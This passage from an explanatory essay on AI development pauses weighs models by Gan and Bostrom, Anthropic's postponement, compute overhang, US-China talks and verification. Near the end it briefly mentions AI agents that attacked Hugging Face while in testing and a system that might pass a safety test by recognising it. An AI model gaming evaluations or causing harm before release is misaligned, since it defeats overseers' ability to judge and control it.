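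Better evidence about productivity would make the plan's losses much smaller. If the regulator knew that productivity was at least the fitted value, the company could study for 7.5 months and then devote 21% of its computing power to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. This would reduce the five-year value by about 4%, although customers would still lose roughly half the value of the first two years. The remaining risk would again be about 8%.

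#### How far to trust the result

The ceiling offers less protection than it appears to. Thirty months with the hazard at the ceiling would carry a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan's plan is far safer because it keeps the hazard well below the ceiling for most of the period.

Other forecasters also think AI is much less dangerous than the 75% implies. Gan cites a group that put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians between 5% and 10%. He finds that the required productivity stays the same at these lower risks, but only because he lowers the ceiling along with them. If the ceiling stays where it is and the full-speed risk is 10%, the final model's risk is only about four times the ceiling, and a little over six months of concentrated safety research would be enough. Someone with this view has much less need for a year's delay.

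Doubling the full-speed period to 36 months lowers the minimum productivity from 0.57 to 0.50, and the plan then needs 0.59. But it also raises the loss of five-year services from 13% to 43%, because customers wait four years.

The most important assumption is that knowledge gained early stays useful. If half of it becomes useless by the time AI reaches the top level, the plan needs a productivity of about 1.07, which is higher than the fitted value. This is the bacteria problem again. No observation yet settles how much alignment knowledge from one generation of AI still applies to a much stronger one.

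Gan also assumes, in effect, that Amodei's gold mine is endless. In Gan's model, a company that spends a year studying the same AI removes as large a fraction of the later hazard in the twelfth month as in the first. Belrose would expect researchers to soon run out of useful things to learn from an AI that never changes. If she is right, long pauses are worth less than Gan's model implies, and a series of short pauses with new AIs in between might be worth more.

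### What companies do with the time

Delays of the same length can have very different effects. Gan compares six rules, five of which delay progress by up to a year. He tests them with safety research at its fitted productivity and again at a quarter of that. In both cases, he adjusts the danger of the models so that the risk at full speed is 75%, and starts each pause at its best moment.

| Rule | Longest delay | Change in risk at fitted productivity | Change in risk at a quarter of it |
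|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 12 months | −58.6 points | −15.3 points |
| Pause, with research computing moved to safety | 12 months | −54.8 points | −20.8 points |
| More safety research, taken from customers' share | None | −29.1 points | −7.4 points |
| Pause, with all computing power serving customers | 12 months | −12.3 points | −6.4 points |
| Ceiling, met by slowing down just enough | 12 months | −10.5 points | +24.5 points |
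| Only older models may help with AI research | 12 months | −6.8 points | +12.1 points |

The two pauses are equally long, but at the fitted productivity one reduces the risk more than four times as much as the other. The weaker one resembles the AI Futures Project's temporary pause. Extra safety research with no delay reduces the risk more than that pause does in both columns. A critic of delay could reasonably use this result to argue for requiring more safety research without delaying releases. But the largest reductions come from rules that combine delay with more safety research.

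The last two rules can increase the danger because they slow the company down most towards the end, when the models it is running are already dangerous. If safety research is weak, the risk added by the extra months outweighs what the company learns in them. A ceiling on monthly risk could do the most harm in this form, although it seems the most direct way to make AI safer. A company that studies safety first would meet the same ceiling with far less total risk.

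Extending Gan's pause calculation also narrows the gap between Amodei and Lifland. Reducing the risk from 75% to 5% would take almost four years if safety research kept its usual 5% of computing power, but about 15 months if the company put everything into safety. "Many years" and "a year or two" can therefore both be consistent with the same research productivity, given different amounts of effort.

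### Early and late pauses

Some participants in the 2023 debate wanted what Astral Codex Ten calls a "surgical pause". Companies would pause development just before AI became dangerous and resume just before a rival caught up. If China were two years behind, the ideal pause would last just under two years. Since the timing of both moments is uncertain, supporters would be very conservative in estimating them.

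Gan shows that waiting also has a cost when the timing is known. The value of a short pause, per month, is

(knowledge gained in a month × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

At the start of his 18-month period, the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. A month of ordinary safety research at that point removes 0.117 from the total hazard of 1.386. This benefit shrinks as the models improve. After month 15.9, a pause does more harm than good, because the company already has a dangerous model and little future danger remains for new knowledge to prevent.

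If productivity stays constant and knowledge lasts, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start. If the company moves its research computing to safety work, the pause cuts the risk from 75% to 15%.

The main reason to wait before pausing is that stronger models might make safety research more productive. Gan finds that pausing at the start is still best even if productivity triples over the period. If half of the early knowledge becomes useless instead, the best time moves to about two months in, but waiting gains almost nothing. Waiting helps noticeably only when both things happen. Pausing just after month nine is then best, and leaves a risk of 27% instead of 30%. On these figures, a regulator loses little by pausing too early but loses most of the benefit by missing the last few months.

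This model begins only when AI can fully automate software engineering, so even an early pause in it comes later than any pause a company could have made in 2023. Gan's result therefore does not support the claim that the 2023 letter's timing was right. It counts against waiting until the final few months, and so favours a surgical pause with a generous margin.

A ceiling on monthly risk can leave few or no workable start dates for a pause. If productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, no start date lets a 12-month pause satisfy the original ceiling. If the ceiling is about three times as high, the pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8. Too much of the company's knowledge fades before the end if it pauses earlier, and by month 15.8 it is about to break the ceiling. The regulator would have to choose a date within this window of about ten weeks without knowing how productive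 safety research was.

A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points even when safety research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company then moves faster through the stages at which its models are dangerous to run. The benefit disappears if the pause begins after month 12.8. The result also assumes that a company can advance faster without making each step more dangerous, which people who worry about an overhang reject.

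### What Anthropic did with six weeks

Anthropic's postponement of its next training run is a small real-world example of a company trying to use extra time to make AI safer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no security incident prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. It was also writing its own replacements for outside software.

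Most of this work protects Anthropic from hackers and thieves. This is valuable because a stolen model could help criminals or speed up a rival, but better security would not correct a model's bad aims. The work closest to alignment is an effort to improve the training data and the simulated tasks on which models learn. Anthropic also says it will assess whether important new algorithms are safe, and whether people can monitor them, before using them in training.

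All these figures measure effort. The number of repaired flaws doesn't show how many serious ones remain, and the number of people on safety projects doesn't show how much safer the next model will be. Anthropic could also have moved the staff without postponing anything. Lifland estimates that the postponement barely delays dangerous capabilities, so moving the staff probably matters more than the delay itself.

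Outsiders cannot easily check even the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The author still believes Anthropic moved something, because its stock-market prospectus in October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Amodei says embedded evaluators have begun working with the company. If they can see the plans and staff assignments, they could at least confirm what happened during the delay.

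Even perfect records of those six weeks would be weak evidence about a delay of several years. A company can fix its easiest problems first, and it can move its best engineers to safety only once. Progress in the later years of a long pause would depend on researchers continuing to find new ideas while studying the same models.

Researchers can find out for certain whether their safety methods work on stronger AI only by building it. Pacing development would let them test the methods on each new generation, at the risk that the methods fail badly on one of them. A halt would avoid that risk, but whoever lifted it would have to rely on methods that had never been tested on the systems they were meant to control.

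## Whether a delay would hold, and what happens when it ends

A delay meant to provide a year of safety research is worthwhile only if it takes effect and lasts. In the cost-benefit sum, g is the number of months by which a measure actually delays a dangerous system. Critics give four reasons to expect that g will fall far short of the announced length or that the delay will leave the world worse off. Chips and methods may accumulate while training stops. Careless developers may continue while careful ones wait. China may catch up. And Congress may pass a much worse pause than the one campaigners designed.

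### Chips and methods that pile up

A ban on training doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from having ideas, and every company can use the accumulated chips and ideas when the ban ends. Astral Codex Ten describes the fear that progress would then come in one giant jump instead of gradually. Gradual progress seems safer because developers can find faults in simpler systems before they build more complex ones.

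Chips would probably keep accumulating during a delay. Hock Tan, who runs the chip company Broadcom, told CNBC in September 2026 that the debate about a slowdown had not changed his long-term outlook at all, Asianet Newsable (2026) reported. He expects demand to stay strong as AI moves from training into commercial products. Tan has a financial interest in chip sales, but a pause that still let companies serve customers would give them a reason to keep buying chips.

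Suppose a company's computing power doubles every six months and it trains nothing for a year, so it ends the year with four times as much. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of progress that cuts the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that progress continued during the pause, the company's first new training run could match one that would have needed 12 times its earlier computing power using the old methods. The 12 is probably too high, since researchers would have fewer large experiments to learn from.

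Capability rises much less than that. In Gan's model of the 18 months between automated software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts, quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. The speed from this source therefore doubles every year, and the whole period needs a fixed amount of research. If the company pauses for the first 12 months, and nobody discovers new methods in that time, it finishes in the month T for which

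2^(T/12) − 2 = 2^(18/12) − 1

The right side represents the research that a company does in 18 months without a pause. The left side represents the same amount done between month 12 and month T. This gives T = 23.2, so a pause of 12 months delays the final model by only 5.2. Limiting chip production as well changes the result:

| Computing power during the pause | Amount at the end of it | Development time afterwards | Delay to the final model |
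|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every six months | 4 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| Doubles once | 2 times | 14.4 months | 8.4 months |
| Stays the same | Unchanged | 18 months | 12 months |

All three rows assume that computing power goes back to doubling every six months afterwards. In the first row, the company works at twice the usual speed when it resumes and is still about 35% faster than usual when it reaches the final model.

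Whether that hurry matters depends on how risk varies with speed. Gan assumes that each step forward carries the same risk at any speed, but notes that catching up could add danger if risk rises more steeply. If taking a step twice as fast makes it twice as risky, catching up makes the last step 1.35 times as risky. But the company has also had 5.2 extra months of ordinary safety research, which at Gan's fitted productivity reduces the danger to 0.64 of what it would have been. Together, these effects make the last step 0.86 times as risky as it would have been without the pause. At a quarter of that productivity, the last step is 1.21 times as risky. If the company moves its idle research computing to safety during the pause, the figure drops to about 0.90 even at the lower productivity. An overhang is therefore most harmful when a company makes little use of the pause to improve safety.

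Governments could also avoid the jump by lifting a pause in stages. They might double the size of the largest permitted training run every six months, starting from its size when the pause began, so that nobody could use the whole stockpile at once. Companies would then own far more computing power than they could legally use for training, and would lobby hard to use it.

Methods are harder to hold back than chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that limits on computing power alone are unlikely to slow the invention of better methods dramatically. Limits 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train frontier models in 2025 might do so, but they would also rule out a great deal of ordinary work. A government that limits chips but not research should therefore expect some overhang.

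### When only the careful stop

A voluntary pause appeals most to the companies that are already the most careful. If only they stop, companies that worry less about safety take the lead.

The investor Gene Munster, whom Asianet Newsable also quotes, called this a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both prefer slowing down together to racing, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. Munster compared Amodei's proposed slowdown to a car going from 200 miles an hour to 195. Anthropic's six-week postponement fits that description so far, by Lifland's estimate.

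A compulsory rule removes most of the problem among companies in the same country. Belrose predicted in 2023 that developers would still find ways around it. Illegal labs would rent computing power abroad, the least cautious researchers would work, perhaps remotely, for labs in countries without a pause, and legal companies would exploit the definition of a frontier model, for instance by building a model with fewer parameters than GPT-4 and using it more efficiently. Some of this would surely happen. But only a handful of companies can afford frontier training, and a limit based on computing operations, like the Sanders bill's, is harder to evade than one based on a model's size.

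George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, pointed out that models capable of dangerous behaviour already exist, including some that anyone can download. A delay would not recall those models. Their existence is a good reason to spend on defence, but it has little bearing on whether to build something more dangerous.

### The lead over China

If the US alone stopped, China would catch up in about six months according to Scher and colleagues, or about a year according to the AI Futures Project. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how a country six months behind could need a year. The follower's progress in a month is

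own research + 0.106 × the remaining gap

The second term represents what the follower learns from the leader. At first this supplies 81% of the follower's progress, but once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and less remains to copy. Gan fitted his model to the AI Futures Project's figures of six and 12 months, so it doesn't confirm either one. It does show how much the catch-up time depends on chips, since a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

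On these figures, the US could pause for some months and still be ahead when it resumed, though with a smaller lead to use later. A badly chosen rule could be worse than a pause. Gan finds that two domestic rules, a ceiling on monthly risk and a requirement to use only older models for AI research, lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one if the follower keeps racing. Both rules slow the leader most towards the end, when the follower can catch up and have very capable models of its own. The second rule resembles Amodei's waiting period. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spreads the delay more evenly and avoids this problem.

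#### How the governments reacted

President Trump rejected the September 2026 proposals within days. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that he told reporters the US was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He also told an audience in Los Angeles by telephone that a slowdown would help China and his political opponents. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, replied, "You're right. We're not going to let that happen, sir." Huang's company would have sold fewer chips if training had slowed, so his agreement adds little evidence for Trump's claim.

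Trump also called the idea that AI could destroy the world a hoax, which affects how to interpret his objection. Someone who thinks the danger is real can object to the US stopping alone and still want both the US and China to stop, but if Trump thinks it is imaginary, he has no reason to want even a perfectly enforced agreement with China.

Beijing was equally dismissive. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". According to TechRadar, Beijing also said the proposals came from a Cold War playbook. The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian report relaying the Washington Post, traces that phrase to a column in the state newspaper Global Times. The column accused the American companies of wanting to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of rule-making. In an article published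 the same weekend, China's minister of state security complained that some countries use national security as a pretext to deny others advanced technology.

A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that pacing is a way to preserve the American lead. In his essay, Amodei called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the US and the world, and he wants democracies to agree among themselves before they approach China.

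#### The talks since 2024

The same suspicion derailed talks in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American delegation went to Switzerland to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side dismissed the worry as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Yet in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

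The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing talks with China on AI until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. As late as May, Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. By September the two governments were holding such talks alongside trade negotiations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

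In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, had urged the negotiators to discuss pacing. The published results are narrower. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the governments agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. According to Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

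On the same day, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that the US opposed "globalist regulation" and anything else that would control or stifle the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Neither government has announced a limit on how capable a model may become. Shared tests and an incident channel would help a future agreement, but they fall far short of one.

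### Checking that everyone has stopped

Rivalry and selective compliance would matter much less if every developer had to stop and could check that the others had stopped. Such checks are conceivable because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few companies can make, and the data centres that hold them use enormous amounts of electricity.

Scher and colleagues would start with existing chips, because the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for them through supply records, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, since each country would assume the other was hiding some. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips at first, because methods for checking their use remotely are immature.

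Recent American export policy shows that this approach can cut off supply, but the US has had to keep closing gaps in its rules. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November the US tightened those rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in other countries. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. A shared inspection system would need cooperation from China, the country these controls aim to restrain.

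Inspections also don't stop a country from breaking an agreement openly. If it already has the data centres, it can begin forbidden training quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would need a decade or more if the chips and their supply chain were dismantled, but they would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

#### How long an agreement could last

Gan asks when two rival governments would keep to a pause voluntarily. Both gain from a mutual pause, because the risk of catastrophe falls and neither pulls ahead. But each would gain from advancing in secret while the other waited. Monitoring deters this if it detects the cheating while the other country still has time to respond. The less time there is to respond, the more intensive the monitoring must be, and neither country will accept monitoring if its burdens outweigh the benefits of the pause.

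The time the follower would need to catch up shrinks during a pause, even when nobody cheats. The gap between the countries stays the same, but the follower's computing power keeps growing, so it could close the gap faster if it tried. In Gan's example, catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause and only 5.74 months after two years. Monitoring becomes too expensive once that time falls to 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. If both countries carry out verified safety research, a pause is worth more to each of them, and the agreement stays workable until month 25.5.

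The dates depend on payoffs that Gan assumes, but they cast doubt on long pauses. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario for cooperation between the US and China, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. Those five years are almost twice as long as a pause could last in Gan's example, even with the monitoring that uses fewer resources. The model also includes only the resources that monitoring uses. Gan cites work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. For example, a government may worry about what foreign inspectors will learn in its data centres.

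Limiting chip production would prevent an overhang and also make cheating slower. In Gan's model, the response time shortens as computing power grows, so freezing computing power would largely stop it from shortening.

#### Promises that depend on the other side

A conditional commitment is a promise to stop if the other side does the same under inspection. It avoids the prisoner's dilemma because neither side has to stop first and hope the other follows. Both companies and governments can make such promises.

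China would still need a reason to accept a deal. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think it will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. A threat might persuade China to negotiate, but it would also strengthen the belief that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back.

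Letting China catch up before the pause would remove its main objection but make the agreement harder to keep, because neither side would have a lead that gave it time to respond if the other cheated. In Gan's model, an agreement between equals holds only if a side that cheated would need a lead of at least 6.89 months to gain a decisive advantage.

### The pause that Congress might pass

In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose a pause. He was responding to the data-centre moratorium that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed earlier in 2026.

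He thinks only an unusual alliance of the populist left and right could pass a pause, and moderates in Congress distrust ideas that appeal to both. If the alliance did win, people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies would outnumber those worried about extinction, and would decide the details. The law might delay new products but let companies keep developing stronger models internally. It might stop construction without controlling chip exports. Politicians who wanted a victory before the presidential primaries would pass the domestic part and leave the treaty for later.

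Many policies are still worth having if campaigners get only half of what they want. Leicht thinks a pause is different because its value depends on an international treaty, which is the hardest part to achieve. If America paused alone, chips, money and researchers would move to places where American voters have no say. Even a treaty could fail if one country stayed out and hosted the industry. He considers it lucky that several private companies now lead the field, that democracies control most of the supply chain, and that companies use new methods about as soon as their chips allow, which leaves little overhang. He doubts that an industry rebuilt after a pause would have the same advantages.

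Leicht expects damage even if the proposal fails, because condemning it would be an easy way for moderates to show that their own ideas were not hostile to growth. Campaigners hope that a radical demand will make milder ones look reasonable. Leicht says this works only if some moderates want a milder version of the same thing, and he saw none who did. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the moratorium within hours.

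Later events support him only in part. The employees' letter in July and Amodei's proposals in September were milder versions of the same demand, though the Hugging Face attack probably did more than any campaign to prompt Amodei's proposals. Leicht's prediction about the form of a pause looks more accurate, since the Sanders bill is national legislation and no government supports a treaty to go with it.

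Leicht would start with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then build up independent assessors, and pass narrow laws against the problems they find. A supporter of delay could accept all of this, since a later pause would need the same assessors. The two sides would disagree about whether there is time to do it in that order.

#### Whether one pause makes the next easier

Some supporters of an immediate pause value it partly as practice for later ones. Governments would already have inspectors and legal definitions, and voters would have seen that they can control the pace of a technology. Waiting for the ideal moment would work only if a government could stop an industry almost overnight.

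Governments can sometimes act fast, as they did with the export controls that made Anthropic suspend two Claude models. But halting research would take much more preparation than halting sales.

Practising with one pause can also create opposition to the next. Pandemic lockdowns taught governments how to impose restrictions, but left many people determined to resist them next time. A pause that let China catch up without visibly averting any danger would probably make a second one harder to pass. The argument from practice therefore supports a first pause that is modest, mutual and easy to check.

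### Which delays the objections count against

The China objection and selective compliance count against delays that bind some developers but not their serious competitors. They apply to a worldwide agreement only to the extent that countries can cheat. Leicht's argument is mainly about an American pause passed in a hurry. Nearly every objection applied to the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, because it was short, had no method of verification, and did not limit chip production.

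Any delay that lets chips accumulate and then ends abruptly risks an overhang, and lengthening the pause doesn't help. After a two-year pause, a company whose computing power doubled every six months would have 16 times as much. In Gan's model, the final AI system would still arrive only about a year late.

Any delay would weaken over time, because better methods gradually allow smaller and cheaper computers to do dangerous work. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten tried a forecasting tool that predicted an AI takeoff by 2040. Even with drastic limits on computing power, the tool's predicted date moved back only to 2070. Governments would eventually have to restrict ordinary computers or let the delay end.

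Matthew Barnett raised the opposite worry in the 2023 debate, that a temporary pause might continue indefinitely and then either collapse, releasing a huge overhang, or need ever harsher international enforcement. Astral Codex Ten thought such enforcement was unlikely to lead to global tyranny, because treaties usually fail because countries refuse to sign them or ignore them. The risks of collapse and harsher enforcement are both reasons to agree, before a pause begins, on the conditions for ending it, and to lift it in stages.

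## What waiting costs in lives and growth

If advanced AI would cure diseases, people who die during a delay lose years that a faster schedule might have given them, even if the delay holds and researchers use it well. Those lost years are an opportunity cost of delay and belong in the cost-benefit analysis.

### The break-even for a year's delay

About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of a world population of 8.3 billion. The assumption most favourable to speed is that AI would prevent all these deaths from the day it arrived. In that case, 0.75% of people would die because of a one-year delay, whereas extinction would kill everyone. If only people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

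Weaker assumptions lower the threshold:

| What AI would do without the delay | Fall in extinction risk that justifies waiting a year |
|---|---|
| Prevent every death | 0.75 points |
| Prevent half of deaths | 0.37 points |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.075 points |
| Prevent every death, but only if it doesn't kill everyone first, which has a 75% chance | 0.19 points |
| Give people who would have died another ten years each | 0.19 points |

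The fourth row is lower because a dying patient gains nothing from a cure if the AI that finds it then kills everyone. The fifth row compares the ten years of life that each person saved would gain with the roughly 40 that extinction would take from the average person.

A slow rollout of new medicines lowers the threshold less than one might expect. If cures took 20 years to reach everyone, a one-year delay would push the whole rollout back a year, and the world would still lose about a year of their full benefit. The threshold falls much further if ordinary medical research would have found the same cures a little later.

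These thresholds are small compared with the risks that many supporters of delay have in mind. In Gan's example, a year's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by about 35 percentage points, nearly 50 times the highest threshold in the table. But for someone who puts the risk at 1%, a year's pause would have to remove three-quarters of it to meet that threshold. At that level of risk, the opportunity-cost argument is hard to rebut unless safety research is extraordinarily productive or future generations count as well.

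The same arithmetic applies to short delays. If Anthropic's postponement delays AI by two or three days, as Lifland estimates, it needs to lower the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points to be worth it, even if AI would end all death.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom did as much as anyone to spread the fear of misaligned AI, so his 2026 paper surprised many of his readers. In it, he compares building superintelligence to heart surgery on a patient with severe coronary disease, who may die on the operating table but will die within months without the operation. He argues that everyone alive is already dying too, and that refusing the risk therefore isn't safe. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which people who want a ban often use. He also replies to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone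 Dies*, by saying that one could equally claim everyone dies if nobody builds it.

The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. Bostrom leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work and omits exotic considerations, such as whether AI systems have moral status.

His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He takes the average person to have about 40 years left, because world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He then supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. At that constant rate, a person would live on average for 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that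 the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97.1%. The limit is that high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, for example because ageing proved too hard to stop, the limit would be 33.3%. If it also made each year twice as good, the limit would be 66.7%.

Expected lifespan is a poor guide to which risks people would accept. Bostrom himself points out that few would take a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. The calculation also leaves out the most obvious alternative, launching later, when the risk is lower.

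### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets the launch date vary. Each year of safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. With a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the formula gives 18.6%. A world that starts with a 50% risk should therefore wait 9.4 years for it to fall that far, and then launch.

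In Bostrom's model, very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does so because the work is soon done. The model favours the longest waits when the initial risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. With an initial risk of 1%, it nearly always favours launching at once.

But Bostrom's death rate greatly overstates the harm of waiting. At 2.5% a year, about 570,000 people would die every day, more than three times the number he gives. The 2.5% comes from treating a 40-year life expectancy as if people were equally likely to die in any year, when most of the world is fairly young and will die decades from now. The formula should use the share of people who would die during the wait, currently about 0.75% a year. The last column below uses that rate and changes nothing else.

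| Initial risk | Share of risk removed each year | Bostrom's best wait | Best wait at today's death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11.4 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20.1 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

The longest waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But in one of the most plausible rows, the correction lengthens the wait from eight months to roughly a decade, even without giving any weight to future generations. Bostrom's general point holds, since the waits remain finite and a low risk with slow progress still favours an immediate launch.

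He also tests what happens if people care less about the distant future, discounting each later year by 3%. Centuries of extra life then lose most of their value, so there is less reason to hurry. With the death rate Bostrom assumes, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the best choice changes from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years. Yet if life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, an immediate launch is best again in both cases. Impatient people want a much better life soon, so a large enough improvement in quality makes discounting a reason to hurry.

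### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom's first timing model assumes that someone could launch superintelligence today. His later one splits the wait into two phases. In the first, nobody can build superintelligence yet, so safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. In the second, it exists but its developers hold it back. He expects a burst of safety progress in the first weeks or months of the second phase, because researchers can finally examine the system itself and use it to help with their work. He expects fairly fast progress for perhaps a year after that, then slower progress as the easier problems run out.

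If safety progress follows this pattern, a month of delay improves safety most just after the system exists. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts from a few months to a few years. When developers can also speed up the first phase, it is often best to do so, to reach this productive period sooner. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom's proposal to build quickly and then pause before launch is the surgical pause of the 2023 debate with a new argument for it. It conflicts with Gan's finding that a 12-month pause is usually best at the start. The two models differ on when AI is dangerous. Gan assumes that running a powerful AI is dangerous every month, even if the company never releases it, whereas Bostrom places nearly all the danger at launch. Bostrom considers a version in which the death rate doubles once the technology exists,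 which shortens the best pause, but he still assumes researchers can safely keep and study the unreleased system. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. If a system can do its damage before launch, hurrying to build it and then pausing is much riskier than Bostrom's model implies.

In another version of Bostrom's model, developers test the system repeatedly during the pause, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. Bostrom finds that developers do better if they launch early after good results and wait after bad ones than if they fix the date in advance. But he assumes that the results depend only on how dangerous the system is. A system like Astra might pass because it recognised the test, and the developer would then launch it earlier.

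#### Pauses that backfire

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for several reasons besides the usual worries about China and accumulated chips. A pause with an exemption for national security could move AI research into the military, where fewer outsiders could check it and more of the work would go towards weapons. A pause might also cause a recession, and people who expect to become poorer may fight harder over what is left. If campaigners fail to win a pause and no disaster follows, the public may ignore the next warning.

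He shares Barnett's worry that a temporary pause might never end, and suggests how this could happen without anyone deciding that it should. If the people in charge were always healthy and middle-aged, each of them would personally gain from waiting another 20 years. By then, a new group of healthy, middle-aged people would be in charge, with the same reason to wait.

The risks vary with the kind of pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, since that needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But leads are now only a few months long. A government moratorium could last longer but might be hard to lift, especially if it grew out of a popular movement against AI. A worldwide ban would leave nowhere for development to continue, which makes it the most effective kind of pause and also the most likely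 to become permanent. He gives no probabilities for any of this and says the paper does not by itself support a particular policy.

### Whether AI would deliver long lives

The 1,400-year figure is an assumption about what superintelligence could do, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely it is. He calls the figure conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But preventing ageing altogether would be a far greater achievement than anything medicine has managed, and the treatments would have to reach poor countries as well as rich ones to prevent 62 million deaths a year.

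Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then years to spread around the world. He expects superintelligence to do far better, but it would still need to learn how its treatments affect human bodies over decades.

Medical progress would reduce the risk of dying while waiting for advanced AI. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. A government that wanted both caution and long lives could therefore spend heavily on ageing research during a delay.

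Most proposals for delay, including the treaty for a worldwide halt, also leave much useful AI in place. Waiting would then forgo only what superintelligence would cure beyond what doctors could cure with the AI they already had. Nobody knows how much that is, but it is less than the full benefit of AI to medicine, which opponents of a pause tend to describe.

### What people want besides more years

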